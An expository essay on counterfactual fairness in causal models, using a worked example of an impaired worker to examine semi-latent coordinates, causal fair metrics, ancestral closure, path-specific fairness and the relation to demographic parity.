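The sensitive attribute is V₂, which can be −1, 0 or 1. Only four combinations of V₁ and V₂ occur: (−1, −1), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

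If a person has the record (1, 1) and we set V₂ to −1, V₁ keeps its value because it is a causal parent of V₂, so the twin is (1, −1). Dividing the twin's V₂ by its V₁ gives the noise U₂ = −1. But U₂ is never −1, so nobody in the population has the twin's record. We can produce the twin by replacing the equation for V₂, but not by adjusting the noise.

Javaloy and colleagues allow for this by requiring the intervened value to be plausible, which they explain as having positive density in the original model. When S has parents, this condition must hold for each combination of the parents' values. For example, a quarter of the population has V₂ = −1, so the value is plausible overall, but it is impossible for anyone with V₁ = 1.

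Similar gaps would appear in realistic models. For example, age is a cause of marital status, and no noise value would make a ten-year-old boy a widower. It is debatable whether fairness requires comparing the boy with a widowed counterfactual version of himself, but the definition by Kusner and colleagues covers every attainable value of the attribute, including being widowed.

Even Gaussian noise causes a milder version of the problem. A worker with P = 4 is two standard deviations above average in exposure. Giving this worker a severity of −2 requires U_S = −4, and only about 3 people in 100,000 have a value that low. A training set of a few thousand records would probably contain no one like that, so the network's output for such a twin would be an extrapolation.

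### The semi-latent space

Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, had already proposed coordinates that avoid the difficulty. Their semi-latent space keeps the sensitive attribute as observed and replaces every other variable by its noise. For the worker's model the map into this space is

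φ(p, s, x) = (p, s, x − 2p + s)

The worker's coordinates are (2, 2, 2), the same numbers that the inverse map gave when the impairment dated from birth. To find a twin, one changes the middle coordinate and applies the inverse of φ, which maps (2, 0, 2) to the record (2, 0, 6).

In these coordinates every person can have every value of S. In the other example, the person (1, 1) has the coordinates U₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1, and changing V₂ to −1 does not require a value of U₂. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* states more generally that interventions on the sensitive attribute can produce records outside the range of the original model. Here the original model can produce four records, and the interventions add two more.

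The map φ also does not require the equation for S. An employer who uses it must know how exposure and impairment affect test scores, but need not know how impairments arise or the distribution of U_S. The predictor from U_P and U_X does not require the equation either, since both of its inputs are coordinates of the semi-latent space. As long as P is recorded, a poor model of the causes of S affects neither φ nor this predictor.

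### A distance that treats twins as identical

The semi-latent space comes from work on individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. Applying this principle requires a measure of how similar two people are. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* uses an invented model to show that ordinary distances between records measure this poorly. In the model, gender affects education, and both affect income. A man with education 1 and income 1 has a female twin with education 0 and income −2. Adding the absolute differences in education and income gives a distance of 4 between them. If the man's noise term for education rises by 0.05, his education rises by 0.05 and his income by 0.1. This moves him a distance of 0.15, three times the change in the noise term, though the change ought to count as trivial.

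Ehyaei and colleagues therefore define a causal fair metric, in their 2024 paper, by two conditions. The distance between a person and any of their twins must be zero, and it must vary continuously with small changes to the noise of the non-sensitive variables. They then prove that every such distance depends only on that noise. In the worker's model, one example is

d(v, v′) = √( (u_P − u_P′)² + (u_X − u_X′)² )

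The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let person 1 and person 2 be any two people, and let person 0 be a twin of person 1. The distance from 1 to 2 is at most the distance from 1 to 0, which is zero, plus the distance from 0 to 2. By the same argument, the distance from 0 to 2 is at most the distance from 1 to 2. The two distances are therefore equal. Replacing either person with a twin does not change the distance, so the distance cannot depend on S.

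Strictly speaking, this is a pseudometric, because a metric is zero only between identical points. The 2023 paper by Ehyaei and colleagues uses the same method to protect an attribute partially, by setting the distance to zero between only some of its values. Such a rule could forbid an insurer to distinguish mild from moderate impairment but allow it to take account of severe impairment.

The formula gives a distance of 2 between the two applicants with P = 2 and X = 4 but impairments of 2 and 0, because their values of U_X are 2 and 0. The first applicant's twin, with a score of 6, is at distance zero from the first applicant. A predictor whose output changes by at most L for each unit of distance must therefore give twins the same prediction, which makes it counterfactually fair. It must also give similar predictions to people with similar noise, which counterfactual fairness alone does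 not require. A predictor that jumped from reject to accept at U_X = 2 would be counterfactually fair but fail this stronger condition.

Computing the distance requires either the structural equations or a way to learn the distance from pairs of people labelled as similar or dissimilar.

### Are the coordinates independent?

The 2024 paper states that the components of the semi-latent space are independent because the noise terms are independent and an intervention sets S. This independence makes it easy to choose a distance for each component separately and then combine the distances.

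The claim is false in the employer's records because P and S, both coordinates of the semi-latent space, have a covariance of 2 and so a correlation of 2/(2 × √2), or about 0.71. They would be independent only if somebody assigned severities without regard to work history. U_P and U_X, the coordinates that enter the fair distance, are independent of each other in either case.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, the same three researchers are more explicit. They define a second model, in which the sensitive attribute has no parents and draws its values from its overall distribution in the original population. For the worker, this means that S is Gaussian with variance 2 and independent of P. The semi-latent coordinates are independent in this second model. The two models coincide when S is a root, but otherwise they describe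 different populations:

| | Observed population | S drawn without regard to P |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of P and S | 0.71 | 0 |
| Variance of X | 11 | 19 |
| Correlation of S and X | 0.43 | −0.32 |

The error does not undermine the causal fair metric, because the proof uses the triangle inequality and involves no probability distribution. It would matter to anyone who relied on independence to train or test a model. Suppose an engineer saw that P was correlated with S, concluded that the noise had been recovered incorrectly, and removed the correlation by regression. The slope of P on S is 1, so the corrected feature would be P − S, which is 0 for the worker and 2 for the twin. P itself was the same for both, so the correction has introduced an effect of S.

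The experiments in the 2024 paper could not have exposed the problem. In both synthetic models, S is a fair coin toss with no causes, and in the real-data experiments, S is sex.

### Whether a predictor may use U_S

The distance above leaves out U_S, as did the fair predictors in the previous section. Yet Kusner and colleagues state that any predictor of the form g(U) is counterfactually fair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a survey from the group that proposed the criterion, similarly allows a predictor to use any variable that S does not cause, which includes U_S.

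Taken literally, permission to use any function of the noise terms is too broad. If S is a root, U_S equals S for every person, so the predictor Ŷ = U_S is the sensitive attribute itself. It passes the test because replacing the equation for S changes S but not U_S. The problem remains when S has a parent, since 0.5U_P + U_S then equals S. Similarly, 1.5U_P − U_S + U_X equals the test score X, although the predictor Ŷ = X fails the definition. When the map from noise to data is invertible, every function of the data is also a function of the noise, so the permission excludes no predictor.

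The predictors X and 1.5U_P − U_S + U_X give the same value for every real person and differ only for twins. The formal definition holds the noise fixed at (2, 1, 2), so the predictor defined on the noise gives the twin 4, while X gives the twin 6. An employer cannot hold U_S fixed and can only compute it from a record as S − 0.5P. This formula gives 1 for the worker but −1 for the twin, and with −1 the noise-based predictor also gives the twin 6. This is the difference between the last two rows of the earlier table.

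The 2024 paper by Ehyaei and colleagues states the criterion for classifiers that take a record as input, and requires the same output for all of a person's twins. In the worker's model, a function of P, S and X satisfies this condition exactly when it depends only on P and U_X. Excluding U_S therefore follows from the criterion when predictors are defined on records, but is an extra rule when they are defined on the noise. Defining them on records is better for a system that an employer would run, because an auditor could check the criterion by submitting a worker's file and the twin's.

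In practice, researchers leave U_S out. In the law-school equations of Kusner and colleagues, race and sex have no noise terms, so there is no U_S to leave out. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* describes holding the exogenous variables fixed "possibly with the exclusion of the protected variable". Javaloy and colleagues trained classifiers of credit risk on German loan data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and gave their fair classifier every recovered noise value except the one for sex. Using a support vector machine classifier, they got an accuracy of 69.75 per cent, against 71 per cent for a version that used all the recorded features except sex, a difference well within the variation between runs. Measured unfairness fell from 2.78 to zero. The zero was expected because the same flow supplied both the classifier's inputs and the twins for the audit.

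The case for using U_S is stronger when the sensitive attribute has causes, because U_S is then only the part of S that the recorded causes do not explain. In the worker's model, U_S has a correlation of 0.71 with S and accounts for half of the variance of S. It might represent a fall at home or an inherited weakness of the spine. Both come before the impairment, as hazardous work does. If an employer may use P because S has no effect on it, which is disputed, the same reasoning seems to apply to the fall.

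Using U_S would also improve accuracy. In the employer's prediction of the later rating, Y = X + U_Y, the best predictor that uses all three noise values has a mean squared error of 1, as low as that of an unrestricted predictor. The best predictor that uses only U_P and U_X, 1.5U_P + U_X, has an error of 2.

However, the gain in accuracy comes from penalising impairment. Among people with the same work history, U_S and S differ only by a constant, so ranking these people by U_S is the same as ranking them by severity. For example, suppose two workers both have P = 2 and U_X = 2, but one has an impairment of 2 and the other has none. The predictor that uses all the noise gives them 4 and 6 respectively, and they differ only because of the impairment. A predictor that receives both P and U_S can also reconstruct S exactly, so the workers are not protected by labelling U_S as "noise".

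Another objection is that U_S depends on which causes the employer records. If the file included falls at home, they would become a causal parent of S and U_S would shrink. A rule that treated U_S differently from recorded causes would then treat the same fall differently depending on whether it was in the file. Silva warns more generally against treating a mathematical construct as a real cause, and a residual such as S − 0.5P is easy to mistake for one. He also argues that deciding which influences to remove from a prediction requires a value judgement. An employer who thinks it fair to consider falls should record them and defend their use openly, as with any other cause of impairment. U_S is a poor substitute for that information, and the case for excluding it is stronger than the case for using it.

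### When the attribute is binary

Many files record only whether a person has a disability. Suppose that S is 1 if 0.5P + U_S is above zero and 0 otherwise, while X = 2P − S + U_X as before. A worker with P = 2, S = 1 and U_X = 2 scores 5. Their record shows only that U_S is above −1, which is true of 84 per cent of people, so no inverse map can recover the value of U_S.

We can still find the twin. The record gives U_P = 2 and U_X = 5 − 2 × 2 + 1 = 2, and setting S = 0 changes the score to 6. We can also adjust the noise instead, choosing any value of U_S at or below −1. Every such value gives the same twin because X depends on U_S only through S. Javaloy and colleagues extend their method to such cases by restricting the noise to the set of all values that produce the desired outcome. The problem does not arise in the semi-latent space because S is itself a coordinate there.

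To train a flow on discrete data, Javaloy and colleagues assume that each discrete variable is the whole-number part of a continuous one, and add a random fraction between 0 and 1 to every recorded value. The noise value U_S that the network returns for S then depends partly on this fraction, so the same record can give a different value each time. A predictor that ignores U_S avoids this problem, but it is still affected by the fractions added to any discrete features it uses. All seven features in the German loan data were discrete, so the inputs to the fair classifier contained some randomness unrelated to the applicants.

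When the noises are independent, losing the exact value of U_S distorts neither the estimated equation for X nor the inference of U_X. Among people with the same P, U_X has the same distribution for those with and without a disability, so the difference of −1 between the two groups' average scores is the true effect of S. If U_X is itself uncertain, for example because the file shows only whether the worker passed the test, abduction must infer a distribution for U_X, but the range of possible values for U_S doesn't affect that distribution. If some unrecorded factor influenced both U_S and U_X, a worker's disability status would be evidence about U_X, and both the estimated equation and the inferred noise could be wrong.

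## Whether causes of the sensitive attribute may be used

The fair predictors in the previous section used P, a worker's past exposure to hazardous work, although P is a cause of the impairment S and has a correlation of 0.71 with it. Researchers disagree about whether a fair predictor should be allowed to use causes of the sensitive attribute.

The disagreement starts from Lemma 1, which allows a predictor to use any cause of S. But some causes reveal the value of S almost exactly, and a prediction based on one of them seems as unfair as one based on S. Anyone who accepts this must either enlarge the set of sensitive attributes or admit that counterfactual fairness permits some unfair predictions.

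Suppose that in each of two racial groups, 90 per cent of people have the same recorded race as their mother. A lender who refuses everyone whose mother belongs to the first group will refuse 90 per cent of applicants from that group and 10 per cent of the others. The mother's race is not a descendant of the applicant's race, so this rule is counterfactually fair as long as the applicant's race is the only sensitive attribute. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about religion. Some earlier researchers looked for proxies only among the descendants of a sensitive attribute, so they would have missed the parents' religion.

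### Ancestral closure

Ancestral closure is the condition that every cause of a sensitive attribute is also counted as sensitive. Kusner and colleagues, who discuss it in one paragraph, state that counterfactual fairness allows a predictor to use a causal parent of a sensitive attribute if that parent is missing from the sensitive set. They reply to readers who find this counterintuitive that "the fault should be at the postulated set of protected attributes" and not with the definition, and that "typically we should expect" the set to be closed under the ancestral relationships in the causal graph. For example, if race is in the set, the mother's race should be too.

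The paragraph has been read both strictly and loosely. Fawkes and colleagues describe closure as an "explicit requirement" of counterfactual fairness, because otherwise a decision-maker could discriminate based on whatever causes the sensitive attribute. Their version is also stronger than the original. It rules out observed causes from outside the sensitive set, and also any unobserved cause that the set shares with another variable. If childhood poverty, which the employer doesn't record, affected both work history and test scores, the set {P, S} would satisfy the 2017 wording but fail this version.

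Chockler and Halpern adopt closure as a rule for a regulator who certifies a bank's lending software. The regulator starts with the legally protected attributes and adds all their ancestors in the regulator's own causal graph. The bank may not base decisions on any of them. Closure does not catch every proxy. A bank might scrape social media for the religious holidays that applicants celebrate, which depend on religion even though the bank's model has no arrow from religion to them. The regulator therefore also checks that no combination of inputs shifts the probability of any value of a sensitive attribute by more than a set fraction of that attribute's standard deviation, unless the regulator has explicitly allowed those inputs. In the worker's case, this check would flag P because it correlates with S, whichever way the arrow between them pointed.

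Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, object that closure is far too demanding. They take it to mean that a modeller must measure and model every ancestor of every protected attribute. In practice, protected attributes are correlated with other features for reasons that nobody has recorded. They tested for such correlations in two standard data sets, COMPAS, which covers American defendants scored by a recidivism tool, and Adult, which covers incomes from the US census. Race was associated with age and sex in COMPAS, and sex was associated with age and race in Adult (p < 0.001 in all four tests of independence). Neither data set contains variables that could explain the associations.

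To represent such cases, Plečko and Bareinboim draw a double-headed arrow, which means that two variables may share unspecified causes outside the model. One of their examples is China's one-child policy, which applied mainly in cities and shifted the sex ratio there towards males, so that sex became correlated with location. Another is religious segregation within cities. A model that requires closure can't represent these associations, which Plečko and Bareinboim call spurious because the protected attribute doesn't cause them.

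Silva replies that closure "was never a fundamental property of counterfactual fairness". He points to the sentence that permits the use of a parent, and notes that the rest of the paragraph addresses only readers who find this counterintuitive. In his view, the definition takes the sensitive set as an input, and choosing that set is a value judgement that no automated procedure should make. A modeller may draw the graph first and then add some, all or none of the ancestors to the set. Silva traces the confusion to the paragraph's bad wording, for which he accepts the blame. The paragraph followed a discussion with reviewers at a 2017 conference that had received an earlier version of the paper. He writes that the heading should have made clear that predictors may use ancestors of protected attributes.

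Silva is right about the wording of the 2017 paper. Its definition does not mention ancestors, and "typically we should expect" is too weak to express a requirement. His reply answers the complaint that counterfactual fairness cannot accommodate spurious associations, but not the related complaint that it fails to control them. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, shows why control matters. In the arrest example of Kusner and colleagues, segregation makes neighbourhood an effect of race, so a fair predictor may not use it directly. Plečko and Bareinboim prefer a double-headed arrow between race and location, since they make no claim about which affects the other. Location is then not a descendant of race, so under Lemma 1 a lender may use it. Whether a lender may use location directly therefore depends on how the modeller draws one arrow, even when the city and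 the lending records are the same.

### The mother's race

When a cause is added to the sensitive set, everything it affects becomes a descendant of a sensitive attribute, so Lemma 1 no longer admits the cause or any of those variables.

If the mother's race is sensitive, a lender may not use it or directly use its effects. Discrimination against the mother may have lowered her wages or limited where she could rent, and either could have affected which school her child attended. None of these effects passes through the child's own race, so without closure the lender may use family income, childhood school and the mother's race itself.

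Nobody in the dispute defends a lender who uses the mother's race. Closure bans it automatically, and on Silva's view a sensible modeller would add it to the set by hand. The two approaches differ on family income. Closure treats it as tainted if the mother's race affected it. Silva's approach leaves the modeller to decide whether a child should be disadvantaged by discrimination against a parent. The modeller could reasonably decide that the child should not, but nothing in the definition requires them to consider the question.

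### Hazardous work and disability

Closure has much stranger results for the impaired worker. It makes P sensitive, and X is a descendant of both P and S, so the only part of the file that neither affects is U_X, the part of the test score that exposure and impairment do not explain. An employer hiring for a skilled trade could not give credit for experience in the trade or for a certificate earned through it.

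Excluding P makes predictions of the later performance rating, Y = X + U_Y, much less accurate. The variance of Y is 12, so an employer who predicts the mean for everyone has a mean squared error of 12. Using U_X alone reduces the error only to 11, while using P as well reduces it to 2.

Without closure, the employer may use P in any way. An employer who wanted to avoid impaired workers could reject everyone with above-average exposure. With a correlation of 0.71, this rule would exclude three quarters of the people with above-average impairment and one quarter of the rest. It depends only on P, so it is counterfactually fair with respect to S.

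Even an employer with no such aim will use P partly as a proxy for impairment. Each unit of exposure directly raises the score by 2 points, but the best predictor from P and U_X is 1.5P + U_X. The coefficient on P is half a point lower because it includes a deduction for the impairment expected from each unit of exposure. For the worker with P = 2 and U_X = 2, the prediction is 5. The twin with no impairment also gets 5, which includes a one-point deduction for the average impairment among people with this work history.

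The employer can remove the deduction by using 2P + U_X, which counts exposure only for its direct effect on the score. This predictor gives both the worker and the twin a 6, the score they would get without an impairment. It is counterfactually fair, and its error is 3.

| What the predictor may use | Predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the file | X | 1 |
| P and U_X | 1.5P + U_X | 2 |
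| P and U_X, with no deduction for expected impairment | 2P + U_X | 3 |
| U_X only, as closure requires | U_X | 11 |
| Nothing | 0 | 12 |

Most of the harm that closure prevents here comes from using P as evidence about S, and preventing only that use gives up far less than banning P does. Chockler and Halpern offer a partial remedy for what a ban gives up. In their account, a bank can ask the regulator to allow a variable such as salary, despite its correlation with a sensitive attribute, by showing that the business could not function without it. It is unclear whether an employer could get P allowed this way, because under their rule an ancestor is a variable "whose value cannot be used in making the decision".

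Counting P only for its direct effect would not make it acceptable to use the mother's race. If her race affects repayment through the family's lost income, counting that effect still penalises the child for what happened to the mother. The calculation separates two uses of a cause, but someone still has to judge whether the remaining use is acceptable.

### Age and marital status

If a lender must not discriminate by marital status, closure makes age sensitive too, because age affects marital status. Years in work, length of credit history and savings all depend partly on age, so the lender could use them only after removing age's influence.

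In American lending, closure looks less radical than it sounds, because age is already protected. Chockler and Halpern list the attributes covered by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Age is therefore sensitive under both closure and the statute, but the statute protects it in its own right, not as a cause of marital status. This overlap would disappear for a company that sells annuities, which pay an income for life. Such a company might well have to treat single and married customers alike, but it could hardly set a price without knowing their ages.

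If age is not treated as sensitive, a lender could refuse everyone over 80 and still be counterfactually fair with respect to marital status, even though the rule would disproportionately affect widows and widowers. The obvious remedy is to protect age directly, as the Act does. A lender who has reason to use age could instead consider only its direct effect on repayment, without penalizing older applicants for the chance that they are widowed.

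A blanket rule thus gives an acceptable answer for the mother's race but a bad one for hazardous work, and for age the answer depends on the product. These cases favour Silva's view that people must choose the sensitive set one variable at a time. That choice matters because a modeller who overlooks the mother's race will get a certificate of fairness for a predictor that uses it.

### Race, one generation back

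Closing the set takes one step for marital status and age, because nothing causes age. For race, it may never end. Fawkes and colleagues point out that in America and many other Western countries, a child's race is correlated at birth with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood. These circumstances affect almost every outcome measured later, and the child's race did not cause them.

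A modeller could respond by adding the parents' race to the sensitive set. This accounts for circumstances that the parents' race caused, such as wages lost to discrimination. But the parents were also born into families whose education and wealth were correlated with race, and some of that wealth, or the lack of it, reached the child. Adding the grandparents' race moves the problem back another generation.

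The modeller wants ignorability, which means that the features people would have under each value of S are statistically independent of their actual value of S. A randomised trial achieves this by assigning treatments at random. Fawkes and colleagues show that closure and independent noise terms together imply ignorability. For race, the modeller would need to find a generation in which race was unrelated to people's circumstances, and to have records of every generation since. Fawkes and colleagues ask when, if ever, anyone would be content to describe their data this way. For this reason they leave race out of their formal analysis, which concerns sex at birth.

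One could also try to stop the regress by treating family wealth, education and neighbourhood as sensitive attributes too. That would leave little to predict from, and these added attributes also have causes.

The regress is a strong argument against expecting closure to produce independence, but a weaker one against closure as a rule about which records may be used. A lender's file has a limited number of columns, and a regulator can strike out the parents' race or religion without tracing anyone's great-grandparents. The regress does make the twins harder to estimate, but it doesn't make the definition of counterfactual fairness meaningless, because the definition never required S to be independent of anything.

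A deeper difficulty is deciding what else would change if a person's race changed. Fawkes and colleagues describe racial constructivism as the most popular view in the social sciences. On this view, racial categories are a social reality, not a biological fact, and are bound up with historical differences in resources and opportunities. A person's counterfactual twin of another race should then perhaps have grown up with different resources too. The contrary view, essentialism, treats race as a trait that could change while the family's circumstances stayed the same. This keeps the counterfactual simple, but the circumstances are then correlated with race without being effects of it, so ignorability fails.

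The choice affects whether a predictor may use, for example, the neighbourhood where someone was born. If the neighbourhood merely shares historical causes with race, a predictor may use it by Lemma 1. If living there is part of what makes someone a member of a race in that society, changing their race also changes the neighbourhood, and a predictor that uses it directly is unfair. Ancestral closure cannot settle which case holds because it concerns the causes of race, whereas the constructivist's question is what race consists of.

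### When the causal graph is only partly known

Some researchers assume that S is a root attribute for a more practical reason. Several causal graphs usually fit the same pattern of independence and conditional independence in the data. Zuo and colleagues call a feature a definite descendant of S if it is a descendant in every graph that fits, a definite non-descendant if it is a descendant in none of them, and a possible descendant otherwise.

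In the worker's data, P, S and X are all correlated, and each pair remains correlated after conditioning on the third variable. All six causal orders of the three variables therefore fit the data, and P and X are both possible descendants of S. A cautious employer could use neither, while an employer who accepted possible descendants would use both and arrive at the predictor X, which gives the worker 4 and the twin 6.

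Assuming that S is a root removes this ambiguity, because every arrow between S and its neighbours must then point away from S. A search along the arrows from S finds all its descendants, so the employer can select the same features as someone who knew the whole graph.

Zuo and colleagues defend the assumption by citing the 2017 paragraph on closure. Their example is that place of origin can affect religion, so if religion is sensitive then place of origin should be too. They conclude that the sensitive attribute will be a root in most cases. This does not follow, because adding place of origin closes the set of sensitive attributes but religion still has a cause. Place of origin is the root of the graph, and an analyst who treated religion as a root would draw the arrow between them backwards.

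In the worker example, the same mistake increases the error fourfold. If S is assumed to be a root, the arrow between S and P must run from S to P, which makes hazardous work a definite effect of impairment. X is also a definite descendant of S, so the employer has no features left and an error of 12. With the true graph, the employer could have used the predictor 1.5P, which has an error of 3. Knowing only that the work came before the impairment would have been enough to establish that P is safe.

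An analyst can sometimes detect the mistake from data. Suppose the file also recorded an inherited weakness of the spine that is unrelated to work history. Among people with equally severe impairments, those with less exposure would be more likely to have the weakness, because something else must account for their impairment. Exposure and the weakness would then be independent overall but correlated once S is fixed, which would show that both arrows point into S. The original three-variable example has no such pattern.

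Doing without the assumption can make predictions less accurate, as Zuo and colleagues found on their random graphs, where S could have causes. With ten variables, a predictor limited to definite non-descendants had an average error of 1.14, against 1.07 with all the true non-descendants. With thirty variables, the errors were 1.02 and 0.85. Using possible descendants too reduced the error to 1.03 in the smaller graphs and 0.80 in the larger ones. Predictions for a person and their twin then differed by about 0.02 on average in both cases, compared with 0.29 and 0.16 when the predictor used every feature. Results varied greatly from graph to graph, but on average a modeller who was unsure of some arrows lost little fairness by using the doubtful features. That average would not reassure the employer in the three-variable example, where the doubtful features include X.

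### Fair and unfair paths

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of S on a prediction as unfair, which is sometimes too strict. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 45.5 per cent of male applicants and 30.4 per cent of female applicants in their data were admitted. Women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates. If the effect of sex through department choice is acceptable, a predictor should keep it and remove only the direct effect of sex on admission.

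In their method, a modeller labels each causal path from S to the outcome as fair or unfair. The method then recovers the noise terms and reruns the equations, with S at a baseline value along the unfair arrows and at its actual value along the fair ones. Silva describes the general idea as breaking an unfair arrow and putting fixed values at its tail.

In the worker's model, the only arrow leaving S leads to the test score. If the employer labels this arrow fair, perhaps because the impairment affects a skill that the job needs, the predicted rating is 4. If the employer labels it unfair and takes zero as the baseline, the predicted rating is 6. P is 2 in both calculations. The labels apply only to paths that start at S, none of which includes the arrow from P to S.

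Chiappa and Gillam's equations show the same omission in the general case. When a background variable causes both S and the outcome, setting S removes the arrow into S, but the background variable's own term stays in the fair prediction unchanged. In their analysis of the Adult data, the sensitive attribute is sex, and they remove its direct effect on income and its effect through marital status. Age and nationality are background variables and remain in use. We cannot decide whether a lender ought to consider nationality by labelling the paths out of sex.

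The method solves part of the problem with P. When the arrow out of S is unfair, it gives 2P + U_X, because it takes the coefficient of P from the structural equation and sets S to the same baseline for everyone. It therefore makes no deduction for expected impairment. However, the direct effect of exposure remains, and path-specific fairness provides no basis for removing it.

Causal paths into S need a separate measure. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* divides a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects, with the spurious part coming from causes that S shares with the outcome. In the worker's model, people with severity 2 score 2 points higher on average than people with severity 0, although the effect of the impairment is −2. The spurious effect is therefore 4 points, and it comes from the greater exposure to hazardous work among people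 with severity 2.

This kind of analysis does not require closure. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) still uses Plečko and Bareinboim's template, which joins the protected attribute to its observed confounders with a double-headed arrow. An analyst can therefore measure the spurious part without deciding whether hazardous work causes impairment or just accompanies it.

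Measuring those 4 points does not establish whether the employer may act on them. Plečko and Bareinboim refer such decisions to the legal doctrine of business necessity, under which a practice that disadvantages a protected group may be allowed if the business needs it. An employer hiring for a skilled trade could probably defend counting experience, but a lender could hardly defend an equally large difference that came from the race of the applicants' mothers.

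## Fair predictions that still differ between groups

A counterfactually fair predictor gives a worker and the worker's twin the same prediction, but its average prediction can still differ between more and less impaired workers. For example, the predictor P + U_X gives the worker and every twin a 4. Across all workers, its correlation with S is 0.63, and its average is 2 among workers with severity 2 and 0 among workers with severity 0.

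When S has causes, this gap does not show that the predictor is unfair or that the noise was recovered incorrectly. An auditor could reasonably draw either conclusion in most published models, because S is a root attribute there, and fair predictors built from exactly recovered noise then also satisfy demographic parity.

### From independent noise to demographic parity

W(s) denotes the features a person would have if S were s. Ignorability requires all the W(s), taken together, to be independent of the person's actual S.

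Suppose again that the impairment dates from birth, so S = U_S. Then W(s) consists of P = U_P and X(s) = 2U_P − s + U_X. For a fixed s, these vary from person to person only through U_P and U_X, which are jointly independent of U_S and therefore of S, so ignorability holds. Any predictor h(U_P, U_X) is then also independent of S, which means it satisfies demographic parity.

Kusner and colleagues gave a version of this argument in the supplement to their 2017 paper and noted that data can refute its conclusion. If S is a root and predictions from the recovered noise still differ between groups, some other assumption of the model must be wrong.

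The argument also requires the record to determine the noise exactly. Suppose again that the employer records only whether an applicant scored at least 3, and predicts from the average value of U_X given that record. Among applicants with P = 2 and S = 2, this average is −0.29 after a fail and 1.53 after a pass. With P = 2 and S = 0, it is −1.53 after a fail and 0.29 after a pass. Its overall mean is zero in both groups, but its distribution differs between them, so demographic parity fails even though S is a root.

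Now let hazardous work cause impairment again, so that S = 0.5U_P + U_S. U_X is still independent of S, but U_P is not, because S now contains it. This also makes ignorability fail, because people with a lot of exposure would score well at any given severity and also tend to have more severe impairments. The noise terms are still independent of one another, the map still has an inverse, and P + U_X is still counterfactually fair. The covariance of P + U_X with S is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and their variances are 5 and 2, so their correlation is 2/√10, or 0.63.

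Fawkes and colleagues prove more generally that counterfactually fair predictors are guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity if and only if ignorability holds in the population the data represent. Ignorability can fail because S has causes or because of how people enter the data set.

### Parity at the twin's expense

The employer can remove the correlation by subtracting S. Regressing P + U_X on S gives a slope of 1, so P + U_X − S is uncorrelated with S and, since all the variables are Gaussian, independent of it. Demographic parity now holds, but the worker gets 2 instead of 4, while the twin with no impairment still gets 4.

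The same conflict appears when the employer looks for the most accurate prediction of the later rating, Y = X + U_Y, under each requirement:

| Requirement | Best predictor | Mean squared error | Worker | Twin with S = 0 | Average at S = 2 minus average at S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 1.5P + U_X | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Demographic parity | X − S | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
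| Both | U_X | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Counterfactual fairness widens the gap between the groups here from 2 to 3. Workers with greater impairment already score higher on average because of their experience, and the fair predictor no longer lowers their scores for their impairment.

Demographic parity removes the gap between groups but doubles the gap between the worker and the twin. The best predictor under parity, X − S, is the residual from the earlier regression that left out work history. Fawkes and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake, in which an analyst fits a model that wrongly assumes ignorability and gets predictions that satisfy demographic parity but have no further causal meaning.

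The employer can satisfy both criteria only if its predictions are independent of work history. Among people with severity s, P is Gaussian with mean s and variance 2. If the distribution of h(P, U_X) is the same for every s, it must also be the same for every value of P, because only a constant function of P has the same average under all of these Gaussians. U_X is the most accurate predictor that is independent of work history. It is also the only feature that ancestral closure allows, so in this model closure reduces accuracy as much as requiring both criteria does.

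Because of this conflict, a training penalty can push a neural network away from the right answer. Some methods compress each record into a code, a short list of hidden variables, and add a penalty to the training loss whenever the code depends on S. If S is a root, the true noise behind the other features incurs no penalty. In the worker's model, the true noise is penalized because U_P has a correlation of 0.71 with S. A network that had recovered the noise perfectly could therefore reduce its loss by replacing P with P − S, even though this brings in an effect of S, as before.

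A better penalty would be based on the model's assumption that U_P, U_S and U_X are independent of one another. For the test score, it would penalise any dependence of U_X on P and S together, but not the correlation between P and S.

### Are the two criteria basically the same?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are equivalent in practice. They prove one theorem in each direction.

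Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity assumes that the latent variables (the noise) are independent of the protected attributes. They argue that no observed variable causes the noise, and that no causal model they know of has an arrow into a protected attribute. They also argue on moral grounds that latent variables stand for what is within a person's control, and that a person's worth should not depend on their race. The proof averages the equation that defines counterfactual fairness over the people in one group, then replaces the distribution of the noise in that group with its distribution in the whole population. This replacement is invalid in the worker's model, because P + U_X averages 2 among people with severity 2 and 0 in the population. The moral argument does not make it valid, because exposure and impairment are correlated regardless of what an employer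 should do about it.

For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter start from any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They call its output u the latent variable and define a new predictor that returns u. By construction, changing S doesn't change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. If we apply this to X − S, u is 2 for the worker and stays at 2 when we set the impairment to zero. But X − S is calculated from the worker's file, and the twin's file, with a score of 6 and no impairment, gives 6 rather than 2.

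Silva rejects this second theorem because, in his view, the proof confuses a mathematical construct with a latent variable that has a causal role. Rosenblatt and Witter themselves call their modification trivial, and they acknowledge an earlier result by other researchers that a predictor satisfying demographic parity need not be counterfactually fair once the causal model is specified. They say that in their own setting the analyst may build any causal model. Silva's objection is right on this point, because the definition takes the causal model as given, as a description of how impairment affects scores. If analysts may choose the model after seeing the predictor, they can declare any predictor that satisfies parity fair, and an employer learns nothing about the impairment from the result.

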